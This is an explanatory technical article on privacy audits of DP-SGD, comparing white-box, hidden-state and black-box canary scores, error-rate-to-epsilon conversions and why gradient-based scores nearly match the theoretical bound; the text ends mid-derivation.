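# White-box and black-box scoring in privacy audits of DP-SGD

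## What does a privacy audit of DP-SGD measure?

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is the standard method for training a machine-learning model on sensitive data with a proven limit on what the model can reveal about any one training example. Ordinary training has no such limit, and an attacker can often work out from the finished model whether a particular record was in its training data. DP-SGD restricts the influence of each example and adds random noise to mask what remains. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy, and that Meta maintains Opacus, an open-source implementation of DP-SGD.

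The privacy proof for DP-SGD gives an upper limit on how much training can leak about any one example, and a privacy audit estimates a lower limit. The auditor plants a test example, called a canary, in some training runs and leaves it out of others, tries to tell the two kinds of run apart, and converts the success rate into the lower limit. The true leak lies between the two limits. Some auditors can score the canary against every noisy update during training, while others have only the finished model's loss on it. Whether the extra access changes the estimate depends on what the proof covers and how the audit calculates the lower limit.

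### Differential privacy

The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, one of which is the other with a single example added. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's randomness, and the datasets stay fixed. Epsilon limits the factor by which one example's presence can change the chance of any outcome. The limit is about 2.7 at epsilon 1 and about 3,000 at epsilon 8. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the worst-case meaning of a value like 8 "dubious". Still, private image classifiers have often needed an epsilon of that size to reach even modest accuracy.

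Delta allows for a small probability that the epsilon guarantee fails. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping delta below one divided by the number of training examples. At about that value, even an algorithm that published one record at random would satisfy the definition. An epsilon also means little without its delta. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that a realistic algorithm with epsilon 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with epsilon 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

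Some papers define neighbours by replacing an example instead of adding or removing one. The two definitions imply each other only up to a constant factor, so their epsilons are not exactly comparable. Modi and colleagues use the add-or-remove version because it allows the tightest analysis of DP-SGD.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD dates from 2013, and Abadi and colleagues developed the analysis that made it practical for neural networks.

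1. Draw a batch by including each training example independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient of the loss, a vector with one coordinate per model weight that gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest.
3. Clip the gradient. If it is longer than the clipping norm C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
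4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ (sigma) is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weights.

For N training examples and learning rate η, this comes to

new weights = old weights − (η / qN) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

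Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, so adding one example to a batch moves the summed gradient by at most C. Without this limit, a single gradient could have any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every direction. Along the direction of the added example's gradient, an adversary must therefore distinguish two Gaussians of equal width whose means are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. Random sampling makes this harder, because the adversary does not know which batches included the example.

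Many implementations depart from this description by shuffling the data and cutting it into batches instead of sampling each example independently, yet they report the epsilon for independent sampling. Wang and colleagues describe a less familiar problem with the division at the end of the step. The usual proof covers the noisy sum, but the batch size it is divided by, whether actual or expected, also depends on whether the extra example is in the dataset. They show that this division can weaken the guarantee for a single step, and that the effect grows with the number of weights. Their audits of four implementations on small datasets found more leakage than the usual proof allows.

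### From single steps to an upper limit

A training run repeats the step thousands of times, and each repetition weakens the privacy guarantee. Accounting methods combine the effects of all the steps into one theoretical epsilon for the run. Adding up the epsilons of the steps gives a valid bound, but one too loose to be useful. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that the total exceeds 10,000 for accurate neural networks. Abadi and colleagues got a much tighter bound by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss through its moments. For a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4, 10,000 steps and a delta of 10⁻⁵, their method gives an epsilon of 1.26, where the best general theorem of the time gave 9.34. Numerical accountants have since become so precise that Gomez and colleagues treat the epsilons they compute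 as exact up to rounding.

The theoretical epsilon limits what an adversary could learn from the transcript, the full sequence of updates and intermediate models. This is because Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define the composition of several mechanisms as the joint release of all their outputs, which in DP-SGD are the noisy updates. Each mechanism can use the outputs before it. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) point out in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* that the accounting also guards against any sequence of gradients with norms of at most C, even if no real training example would produce it.

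The theoretical epsilon also limits what someone can learn from the final model alone, because the final model is computed from the transcript, and no computation on a private algorithm's output can increase the leak. That person may learn much less than epsilon allows, but standard accounting does not determine how much less.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

The definition has an equivalent form that an auditor can put to the test. Suppose an adversary receives the output of a run and must decide whether the canary was in the training data. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without the canary in which the adversary wrongly reports it, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the adversary misses it. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible test, on every pair of neighbours, obeys

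FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ  and  e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) calls the permitted combinations of errors the "privacy region". At epsilon 1 and a negligible delta, an adversary with a 5% false positive rate can detect the canary in at most about 14% of the runs that contain it. If an auditor detects the canary in 60% of those runs at the same false positive rate, epsilon must be greater than 1.

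Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, built an early audit of DP-SGD on this logic, and later audits follow largely the same procedure. The auditor first chooses a dataset and a canary. Because the guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the auditor may pick whatever canary is easiest to detect. An input canary is a training example, often a mislabelled or blank image. A gradient canary is a vector that the auditor inserts directly into the sum of gradients, without a corresponding training example. Nasr and colleagues used the simplest kind, a Dirac canary, which is zero in every coordinate but one and equals the clipping norm there.

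The auditor next trains some models with the canary and some without. From each run the auditor computes a score, a single number that should tend to be higher when the canary was present. The score may use the whole transcript or only the final model. In one experiment that used only the final model, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and scored each by the log-odds it assigned to the canary's label. The auditor then sets a threshold, reports "present" for every run that scores above it, and counts the false positives and false negatives.

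Observed error rates can overstate an attack's success. An auditor who sees no false positives in 500 runs has not shown that the true rate is zero. Auditors therefore replace each observed rate with an upper confidence limit, usually the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the count. Jagielski and colleagues proved that the epsilon computed from these limits is a valid lower bound on the true epsilon at the chosen confidence level, whatever the algorithm under test.

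The proof holds only if the threshold does not depend on the runs in which the auditor counts errors. In the valid procedure described by Modi and colleagues, the auditor picks the threshold on one set of models, discards them, and counts errors on fresh ones. Many published audits use the same models for both steps, including the audit by Nasr and colleagues, who acknowledged that the resulting limit is "technically not valid".

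### Two ways to turn error rates into an epsilon

The direct conversion solves the two inequalities above for epsilon. With the upper confidence limits in place of FPR and FNR,

empirical ε = max{ ln((1 − FNR − δ) / FPR), ln((1 − FPR − δ) / FNR), 0 }

If the limits are 5% for false positives and 40% for false negatives, the first term is ln(0.60 / 0.05), or 2.48. The second term is smaller, so the audit's result is 2.48.

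The other conversion uses Gaussian differential privacy, which Dong and colleagues introduced. An algorithm has this property with parameter μ (mu) if using its output to tell neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a standard Gaussian or from the same Gaussian shifted by μ. They describe a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. At 3, hardly any privacy is left, since an adversary can hold both error rates to 7% at once. One DP-SGD step in which the canary is certain to be included has a μ of 1/σ, the distance between the two bell curves described earlier.

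For two such curves, a threshold at t produces a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(t) and a false negative rate of Φ(t − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Eliminating t gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Again the auditor inserts the upper confidence limits. An exact formula from Dong and colleagues then links μ to epsilon and delta:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

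The auditor fixes delta and solves numerically for epsilon. In the example, μ is 1.645 + 0.253, or about 1.90. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, this gives an empirical epsilon of about 9.4.

The same error counts therefore give an epsilon of 2.48 under the direct conversion and 9.4 under the Gaussian one. The direct conversion uses only the errors at one threshold, and an algorithm with a true epsilon of 2.48 could produce those errors. The Gaussian conversion assumes the shape of the whole curve of possible errors and uses it to infer how an attack would perform at extremely low false positive rates. Those rates determine epsilon at a small delta, but an auditor would need an enormous number of runs to observe anything there. Nasr and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian mechanism with a true epsilon of 1 and an attack with a false positive rate of about 23%. The direct conversion returns 0.3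 even after infinitely many trials, although no attack could do better at that rate. In their test on a worst-case dataset, the direct conversion needed 100 million observations to come close to the theoretical value and the Gaussian conversion needed 1,000, so the choice of conversion alone can change a published estimate substantially.

The assumption holds exactly for a single step that always includes the canary. For complete transcripts, it is often very close. In one published configuration of 2,000 steps, Gomez and colleagues found that the best Gaussian guarantee differed from the exact error curve by about a tenth of a percentage point. But the assumption does not always hold. Modi and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the canary enters with probability one half, so the output follows a mixture of two Gaussians and no single μ reproduces the error curve. They also show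 that hiding the intermediate outputs can break the Gaussian shape. Unless the shape is known, an epsilon from this conversion is an estimate without a formal guarantee.

### What a low result can mean

If a valid empirical epsilon exceeds the theoretical one at the stated confidence level, either the code does not match the proof's assumptions or the proof is wrong. A result far below the theoretical epsilon is ambiguous, because the audit measured how well one attack worked with one canary and one dataset over a limited number of runs.

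The number of training runs limits the lower bound on epsilon that an audit can certify, and the auditor can calculate that limit in advance. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that 500 runs with the canary and 500 without can certify a lower bound of at most 4.54 at 99% confidence, even if the attack never errs. The limit grows only logarithmically with the number of runs. By the same calculation, certifying an epsilon of 8 directly would take nearly 16,000 runs on each side, again with no errors. If an audit with 500 runs on each side returns 4 for a model with a theoretical epsilon of 8, the result is close to the maximum possible and gives little reason to think the model leaks less than the theory allows.

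A weak attack is harder to rule out. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes an audit that used only the final model and reached an empirical epsilon of 7.21 against a theoretical 10 on a small sample of handwritten digits. This was well above earlier audits of its kind because the model was given unfavourable starting weights. Jagielski and colleagues expected such improvements. They considered it hopeless to anticipate every future attack, and compared auditing to cryptanalysis, which can expose a weak cipher and lend some confidence to a strong one but cannot prove it secure.

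The remaining possibility is that training leaks less than the theoretical epsilon permits, because the dataset is not the worst case or because the adversary sees only part of the transcript. Modi and colleagues had difficulty telling this apart from a weak attack when they added a filter to DP-SGD that drops unusual examples during training and leaves the theoretical epsilon unchanged. In several of their tests, audits that found clear leakage without the filter returned values at or near zero with it. They interpret this to mean that either the filtered algorithm is more private than anyone has proved, or existing audits fail to detect what it still leaks.

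## What does each auditor see, and what does it compute?

Before running an audit, an auditor must decide what to observe, what to insert, and what else about the training run to control. Papers usually describe all three choices with one label, "white-box" or "black-box", and Modi and colleagues point out that the literature uses both labels inconsistently. Changing any of the three can change the empirical epsilon, so they are best treated separately.

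### Observation, insertion and control

The transcript gives the fullest view of a run. An auditor with only the final weights sees every parameter of the finished model but not how they changed during training. An auditor who can only query the model sees its outputs. If these include probabilities, the auditor can calculate the loss on a canary, but some services return only a predicted label. More access never puts an auditor at a disadvantage, because an auditor with the transcript can ignore most of it and compute the final model's loss on the canary.

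An auditor who inserts a gradient canary sets its length to C at every step. An input canary's gradient depends on the current model, so it changes direction during training and may be shorter than C. Cebere and colleagues found that, early in training, the same kind of mislabelled image produced a much smaller gradient in a small convolutional network than in a larger residual network. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses an intermediate option, in which the auditor crafts a new input at each step to suit the current weights.

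Auditors use control over the rest of the run mostly to shrink the other training examples' gradients. In the strongest attack in *Adversary Instantiation*, the auditor labels random inputs with the untrained model's own predictions, so that they produce almost no gradient, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the noise doesn't change the model and the gradients stay small. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave the data unchanged and choose the starting weights by pre-training the model without privacy on similar data. Ordinary examples then have small gradients, and the canary stands out. The privacy proof holds for any dataset, learning rate and starting weights, so these are fair tests of it, however unlikely the conditions are in practice.

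The labels do not reliably indicate what an auditor sees or computes. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski) and *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) each use "black-box" both for an auditor who holds the final weights and for one who can only query the model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro call their audit black-box although they give the auditor the final weights, which the auditor uses only to calculate a loss. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) applies "hidden-state" to audits that use only the final model's outputs.

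Naming an audit after the information its score needs makes the labels clearer. Under this scheme, a white-box audit needs the transcript, a hidden-state audit needs the final weights, and a black-box audit needs only the final model's loss or outputs on the canaries. The last column of the table gives each paper's own label.

| Observes | Inserts | Also controls | Score | Source and its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
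| Transcript | Gradient or input canary | How often the canary enters a batch | Inner product at each step | Nasr and colleagues, 2023: white-box |
| Transcript | Many gradient canaries | Nothing else | Sum of inner products over the run | Steinke and colleagues; Agrawal and colleagues: white-box |
| Transcript | Input canary | Nothing else | Mean or highest loss over all the models | Nasr and colleagues, 2021: white-box |
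| Transcript | Gradient canary | All other data and the learning rate | Likelihood that the updates contain the canary | Nasr and colleagues, 2021: dataset attack |
| Final weights | Gradient canary | The steps at which the canary enters | Change in one coordinate | Cebere and colleagues: hidden state |
| Final loss | Input canary | Starting weights | Final loss | Annamalai and De Cristofaro: black-box |
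| Final outputs | Input canary in place of another example | Nothing else | Difference between two outputs | Pradhan and colleagues: hidden-state |
| Final loss | One or many input canaries | Nothing else | Final loss or log-odds | Steinke and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues, 2023: black-box |

Comparisons between white-box and black-box results often change two things at once. Steinke and colleagues pair the transcript with gradient canaries and the final loss with ordinary images, so a gap between their two results could come from either change. The 2021 study is more careful and mostly adds one capability at a time. But when it first gives the auditor the transcript, the score is still a loss, averaged or maximised over the intermediate models, so the small gain it reports there is weak evidence of what a gradient score would have achieved.

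### Scores that use the transcript

Let w_t be the weights after step t, and let G_t be the noisy sum at that step: the clipped gradients of the batch plus the Gaussian noise. Let g_t be the canary's own clipped gradient, computed at the weights w_(t−1) from which the step starts. The per-step gradient score is their inner product,

s_t = ⟨g_t, G_t⟩

To compute the score, the auditor multiplies the canary's gradient and the noisy sum G_t coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The score tends to be higher when the canary is in the batch, because G_t then includes the canary's gradient. For a Dirac canary, the score is C times a single coordinate of G_t.

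The auditor does not need a separate log of the updates. With the batch size and learning rate known, the difference between two consecutive models gives the noisy sum exactly:

G_t = (qN / η) · (w_(t−1) − w_t)

This works only if the developer saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every step. Checkpoints saved every hundred steps give only the sum of each hundred updates.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues built an audit of individual steps on this score. At each step:

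1. Draw two batches independently from the training data.
2. Clip and sum the gradients of each batch, and add fresh noise to each sum.
3. Add the canary's clipped gradient to the second sum, with a probability that the auditor chooses.
4. Take the inner product of each noisy sum with the canary's gradient, and record one score for "absent" and one for "present".
5. Update the model with the first sum and go on to the next step.

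A run of a few thousand steps gives thousands of scores of each kind, where an audit of the final model gets one score per trained model. From these the auditor obtains a lower limit on the leak of a single step. In most of their experiments the canary enters every batch, which leaves out the effect of random sampling and tests only the clipping and the noise. Each step then has a Gaussian privacy parameter μ, and for a whole run these combine as

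μ_run = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²)

If each step has a μ of 0.05, for example, 400 steps together have a μ of 1. This estimate applies to someone who sees every step. It doesn't cover someone who sees only the final model, because the auditor never tested what information remains in that model.

Steinke and colleagues instead compute one score for a whole run, and do so for many canaries at once. The score for a canary is

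S = Σ_t ⟨w_(t−1) − w_t, g_t⟩

where the sum runs over all T steps. Their one-run audit goes as follows:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train one model and save the weights after every step.
3. For every canary, included or not, compute the gradient of its loss at each saved model and clip it to length C. A gradient canary needs no such calculation, because the auditor fixed its gradient in advance.
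4. Take the inner product of each clipped gradient with the change in the weights at that step, and add up the results.
5. Rank the canaries by score. Guess that the highest were included and the lowest were not, and make no guess about those in between.

The share of correct guesses gives a lower limit on epsilon. In their largest experiments, Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 Dirac canaries in one run and gave each its own coordinate so they would not interfere with one another.

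Agrawal and colleagues use a slightly different sum, dividing each g_t by its length before taking the inner product and dividing the total by √T. Dividing by √T rescales every canary's score equally, so it does not affect the ranking. Dividing by the length can affect the ranking of input canaries. A canary could hardly have influenced a step at which its gradient is short, and the sum used by Steinke and colleagues rightly gives such a step little weight. In the sum used by Agrawal and colleagues, such a step adds as much noise to the total as any other. Dirac canaries' gradients always have length C, so both sums rank them the same way if the learning rate is constant.

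*Adversary Instantiation* describes an earlier, similar score. The auditor watches the first steps of training, picks an even number of weights that barely change, and inserts a gradient that pushes half of them up and half down. At every later step, the auditor measures how far those weights have moved apart and multiplies the likelihoods of these distances given that the canary is present.

All of these auditors see the updates after DP-SGD has added the noise. Even a white-box auditor does not see the noise itself, and in the usual setting does not know which batches contained the canary. The only noise-free gradient in the calculation is the canary's own, which the auditor can compute from the canary and the previous checkpoint. An auditor who saw the sums before the noise was added, and knew the rest of the batch, could subtract the other examples' gradients and check whether anything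 was left. This would detect the canary perfectly at any noise level, so the audit would no longer measure the protection DP-SGD provides.

### Scores that use only the final model

Cebere and colleagues found a gradient-like score that needs no intermediate models. Before training, the auditor picks a coordinate j and inserts a Dirac canary there at chosen steps. After training, the auditor computes how far that one weight has moved:

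R = w_0[j] − w_T[j]

Each insertion pushes the weight in the same direction, so R tends to be larger when the canary was present. The auditor can pick j at random, or first simulate training and pick the weight that moves least. Pradhan and colleagues adapt the method to datasets that differ by a replaced example. They give the two versions of the example opposite gradients in the same coordinate, so one version pushes the weight up and the other pushes it down.

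R is closely related to the one-run sum. When g_t is the same vector at every step, the changes w_(t−1) − w_t add up to w_0 − w_T, so the sum does not depend on the intermediate models. For a Dirac canary, S is therefore C times R. The transcript can still help if the auditor knows that the canary entered only at certain steps, because the auditor can then add up those steps and leave out the noise from the others. It also matters for input canaries, because their gradients change as the model changes and the final weights do not show what those gradients were.

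R requires the starting weights. To isolate the effect of hiding the intermediate models, Cebere and colleagues assume that the auditor knows these weights, the dataset and the composition of every batch. They report that common random initialisations add only a little variance and hardly affect the result.

A black-box audit uses the loss score. If the final model gives the canary's label probability p, the standard classification loss is −ln p, and the usual scores are

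−loss = ln p  or  log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

When the probability p is 0.9, the negative loss, log p, is −0.11 and the log-odds are 2.20. Both rise with p, so they rank models identically, and a threshold on one produces the same errors as the matching threshold on the other. The log-odds mainly help an auditor fit a bell curve to the scores, since the loss bunches near zero when the model is confident. Pradhan and colleagues, who test for a replaced example, use the difference between the final model's outputs on the two candidates.

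The usual black-box audit is the standard repeated-training audit with the final loss as its score. The auditor computes each finished model's loss on an input canary and reports "present" when the loss falls below a threshold. If the audit allows it, the auditor also chooses one set of starting weights for all the runs. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained 200 models for each audit of full training, 100 with the canary and 100 without. Steinke and colleagues also have a black-box version of their one-run audit, which follows the same procedure as the white-box version but replaces the sum of inner products with the negative final loss on each canary.

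Cebere and colleagues describe the loss as a "proxy". The canary influences training only through its gradients, and the auditor tries to infer whether those gradients were present from the loss, a single number that also reflects everything else the model has learned. An auditor who sees only labels has even less information. The simplest score in that case is 1 if the model predicts the canary's label and 0 otherwise. Modi and colleagues include a label-only attack among their tests.

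### Where each kind of access occurs

A developer auditing their own training code can have every kind of access listed in the table. They can save each update, insert gradients, and choose the data and the starting weights. If they are checking the implementation for errors, it does not matter whether an outsider could do the same.

Outside the developer's organisation, the closest match to white-box access is federated learning, in which many participants compute updates on their own data and a server combines them into a shared model. Participants see intermediate models during training. Nasr et al. (2021) assume that participants can also insert any gradient, because they send gradients to the server, while Nasr et al. (2023) consider input canaries particularly well suited to this setting because a participant may not always be able to submit an arbitrary gradient.

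When a developer trains a model centrally and publishes its weights, outsiders have hidden-state access. They may also have had some control over the starting point, because developers often take a public model, which a third party may have trained, and fine-tune it on private data. A company that offers its model only as a query service reveals less, sometimes probabilities and sometimes just labels. Modi and colleagues note that developers can often enforce these limits. If a developer computes all the gradients and never publishes a checkpoint, an outside attacker can plant examples but cannot insert gradients or see the transcript.

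## Why does the gradient score capture nearly all of the privacy loss?

A transcript can hold thousands of noisy updates, each with one coordinate per model weight. With a suitable canary, an auditor can reduce each update to a single number without losing any information that would help detect the canary. The privacy proof uses the same reduction, which is why white-box audits can come so close to the theoretical epsilon.

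### One number per step

Let u_t be the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the canary's gradient at step t, and let G_t again be the noisy sum. The auditor computes

x_t = ⟨u_t, G_t⟩ / C

Here x_t is how far the noisy sum extends in the canary's direction, in units of the clipping norm C. Suppose for now that the canary enters every batch, that its gradient has length C, and that the other examples' gradients have no component in its direction. The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, so x_t is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Its mean is 1 with the canary and 0 without it.

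The components of G_t perpendicular to u_t do not help the auditor. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along u_t, the distribution of the noise stays the same, because the noise has the same width in every direction and is independent between perpendicular directions. Adding the canary then shifts only the first coordinate's distribution.

The best use of x_t follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For any false positive rate, the test with the fewest false negatives compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. The likelihood ratio is the probability density of the observation with the canary divided by its density without the canary. For two Gaussians with means 0 and 1, it is

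exp((2x_t − 1) / (2σ²))

The ratio rises with x_t, so no test on a single step can beat a threshold on x_t.

Over a whole run, the ratios multiply, because each step adds fresh noise and the auditor already knows the model from which the step starts. The logarithm of the product is

(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T − T/2) / σ²

so the best test on the entire transcript is a threshold on the plain sum of the x_t. The canary also has indirect effects: it changes the model, which changes the gradients of ordinary examples at later steps. An auditor with the transcript does not need to trace these effects, because each step's comparison starts from the model that the auditor observed. An auditor who sees only the final model cannot separate the steps in this way.

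### The same test in the privacy proof

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, bound the leak of one step as follows:

1. Fix which other examples are in the batch, and take the worst case over all such choices. The other gradients then have a known sum, which cancels out of the comparison.
2. Rotate the axes so that the canary's gradient lies along the first one. Drop the other coordinates, which have the same distribution with and without the canary.
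3. If the canary's gradient is shorter than C, replace it with one of length C. A shorter gradient has the same effect as more noise, so the replacement can only make the canary easier to detect.

This leaves two distributions of a single number. Without the canary, the number is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With the canary, it is drawn from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, but the mean is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. At a sampling rate of 1, telling these distributions apart is exactly the auditor's test on x_t.

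Mironov and his co-authors use Rényi divergence, a family of distances between distributions, but accountants that compute epsilon and delta numerically use the same pair of distributions. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) takes this pair as the worst case for one step of DP-SGD. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) sets out a rule that extends this to a whole run. If two distributions are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of one step on neighbouring datasets, then k independent draws from them are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of k steps.

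*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) notes that for some gradients, reducing vectors to single numbers does not exaggerate the leak, and so does not loosen a bound of this kind. One such case is a canary with a gradient of length C when the other gradients have no component along it. The auditor's data then follow the same distributions that the accountant used, so any gap between the two epsilons must come from the choice of statistic, the conversion to epsilon or the limited number of observations.

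### A run of 100 steps

In a 100-step run with a noise multiplier of 10, a canary that enters every batch raises the mean of x_t from 0 to 1 at each step. The standard deviation is 10, so μ is 0.1 for a single step. At that step, a threshold halfway between the means gives false positive and false negative rates of 48% each, barely better than guessing.

Over the run, the canary raises the mean of the sum from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the sum is only √100 × 10, or 100, because independent noise partly cancels. The run therefore has a μ of 1, and the halfway threshold brings both error rates down to 31%. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, this μ corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.4, which is also the theoretical epsilon because Gaussian privacy parameters combine exactly when the canary enters every batch.

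To recover that value from error counts, the auditor still needs a suitable conversion. Nasr and colleagues show that with the Gaussian conversion, every threshold gives the same μ, given enough observations. The direct conversion reaches the full epsilon only at the threshold where the likelihood ratio equals e^ε, which in this example is a sum of about 488. Roughly one run in 19,000 exceeds that threshold with the canary, and one in 1.9 million without it, so these events are far too rare to observe in a realistic audit.

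### Three conditions

The example relies on three conditions, which Agrawal and colleagues state formally for whole training runs:

- **Full length.** The canary's clipped gradient has length C at every step.
- **A quiet background.** The other examples' gradients have almost no component in the canary's direction.
- **A known direction.** The auditor can work out the canary's direction before the step adds its noise.

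Each condition makes up for an advantage the proof gives the adversary. The proof assumes a gradient of full length, lets the adversary subtract the rest of the batch, and rotates the axes to the canary's direction. A real auditor sees the other gradients only as part of the noisy sum and cannot subtract them, so the auditor needs a direction in which they contribute little.

The cost of missing a condition is easy to calculate. If the canary's gradient has length a_t·C at step t, with a_t between 0 and 1, the run has

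μ = √(a_1² + a_2² + … + a_T²) / σ

If the gradients are half as long throughout the 100-step run, μ falls from 1 to 0.5 and epsilon from 4.4 to about 2.0. If the auditor projects onto a vector at an angle θ to the canary's gradient, the signal shrinks by a factor of cos θ, so a 60-degree error in direction also halves μ.

A Dirac canary meets the first and last conditions by design, because the auditor sets its length to C and chooses its coordinate. The background depends on the model. Cebere and colleagues argue that when a model has far more weights than a batch has examples, ordinary gradients contribute a negligible amount to any one weight. This conclusion holds, although their estimate of a whole batch's contribution, about C times the batch size divided by the number of weights, is too low for gradients spread evenly over the weights. A vector of length C with p equal coordinates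 has C/√p in each. By the variance formula that Agrawal and colleagues derive, the random choice of ordinary examples adds a variance of at most about C² times the batch size divided by p. For a batch of 4,096 and four million weights, this is 0.001C², compared with a DP-SGD noise variance of 6.9C² in their main experiment.

Ordinary gradients can also combine to push a weight steadily in one direction. From a given starting model, this moves the score by the same amount with and without the canary, but an auditor who doesn't know the amount may mistake it for a signal. To test for this, Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of absent Dirac canaries from training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with those from 500 simulations that contained no ordinary examples. The distributions matched at every epsilon they tried, apart from the extreme tails, where there were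 few scores to compare. Steinke and colleagues likewise found that adding ordinary examples to the training set did not affect their white-box results.

In very small models, the background is an obstacle. For a model with 68 weights and a batch of 400, the same variance estimate gives nearly 6C², about the variance of the noise at a noise multiplier of 2.4. Cebere and colleagues audited such a model from its final weights. With a Dirac canary on a randomly chosen weight, the audit's lower bound on epsilon was well below the theoretical value. When they first simulated training and placed the canary on the weight that moved least, the bound was nearly tight.

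The Dirac shape gives the audit no special advantage, because the noise is equally wide in every direction. Nasr and colleagues compared the Dirac canary with one that has the same value in every coordinate and one drawn at random, all scaled to length C, and the Dirac canary did only slightly better. Moving it to a new coordinate at every step made little difference.

### Why input canaries can fall short

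An input canary's gradient changes in both direction and length as the model changes. The change in direction is the smaller problem for a white-box auditor, who can recompute the direction from each saved model. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a changing direction causes no problem as long as earlier training steps determine it, because the noise added at each step has the same standard deviation in every direction.

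The gradient's length is harder to maintain. With the standard classification loss −ln p, the gradient at the model's output for the canary's label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. As the model learns the canary, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks. Clipping can delay the effect of this. For example, a gradient that starts at ten times the clipping norm C still has length C after clipping until it has shrunk tenfold. If the canary is a mislabelled image, a model trained with noise may never learn it, so the gradient may not shrink at all.

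When the length of the canary's gradient changes, the two versions of the summed score give different results. Suppose that in the 100-step run the canary has a full-length gradient for 25 steps and none afterwards. With the inner product ⟨g_t, G_t⟩, the last 75 steps add nothing to the score, and the auditor gets a μ of 0.5, or an epsilon of about 2.0. With a vector of length 1 at every step, the auditor gets a μ of 0.25, or an epsilon of about 0.9.

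Nasr and colleagues craft a canary input whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to the average gradient of similar data, which reduces interference from the background. They estimate that average from separate examples because the auditor may not see the noise-free gradients of the training batch. On CIFAR-10, these canaries gave much higher estimates than mislabelled images, blank images or adversarial examples. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) applies a related idea to select existing examples. It computes the mean and covariance of the training gradients at each step to account for how much they vary in different directions.

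Nasr and colleagues obtained nearly tight estimates for theoretical epsilons below 10 using crafted inputs and a large residual network. They used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps because including the later ones lowered the result. A longer transcript cannot leak less than its own beginning, so the drop must come from the method. The audit extrapolates from a single per-step estimate, which falls when later steps with weaker signals are included. But if the canary is harder to detect later in training, extrapolating from the first 250 steps overstates what it leaks over the full run. Either a shrinking canary gradient or ordinary gradients that increasingly overlap with it could explain the pattern. Nasr and colleagues did not determine the cause, and they did not see this decline when they trained on random pixels and labels.

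### When the canary enters only some batches

In normal training, the sampling rate is far below 1, which greatly reduces the leak. If the canary in the 100-step run enters each batch with probability 0.1, it raises the mean of the sum by 10 instead of 100, while the standard deviation stays close to 100. The run's μ drops to about 0.1 and its epsilon to about 0.34. An auditor who knew which ten or so batches contained the canary could sum only those steps and reach a μ of about 0.32, but the standard proof assumes the adversary doesn't know this.

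Sampling also changes the best statistic. With the canary in the dataset, x_t now has mean 1 with probability q and mean 0 otherwise. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, derives the resulting likelihood ratio for the whole transcript. Its logarithm is

Λ = Σ_t ln(1 − q + q · exp((2x_t − 1) / (2σ²)))

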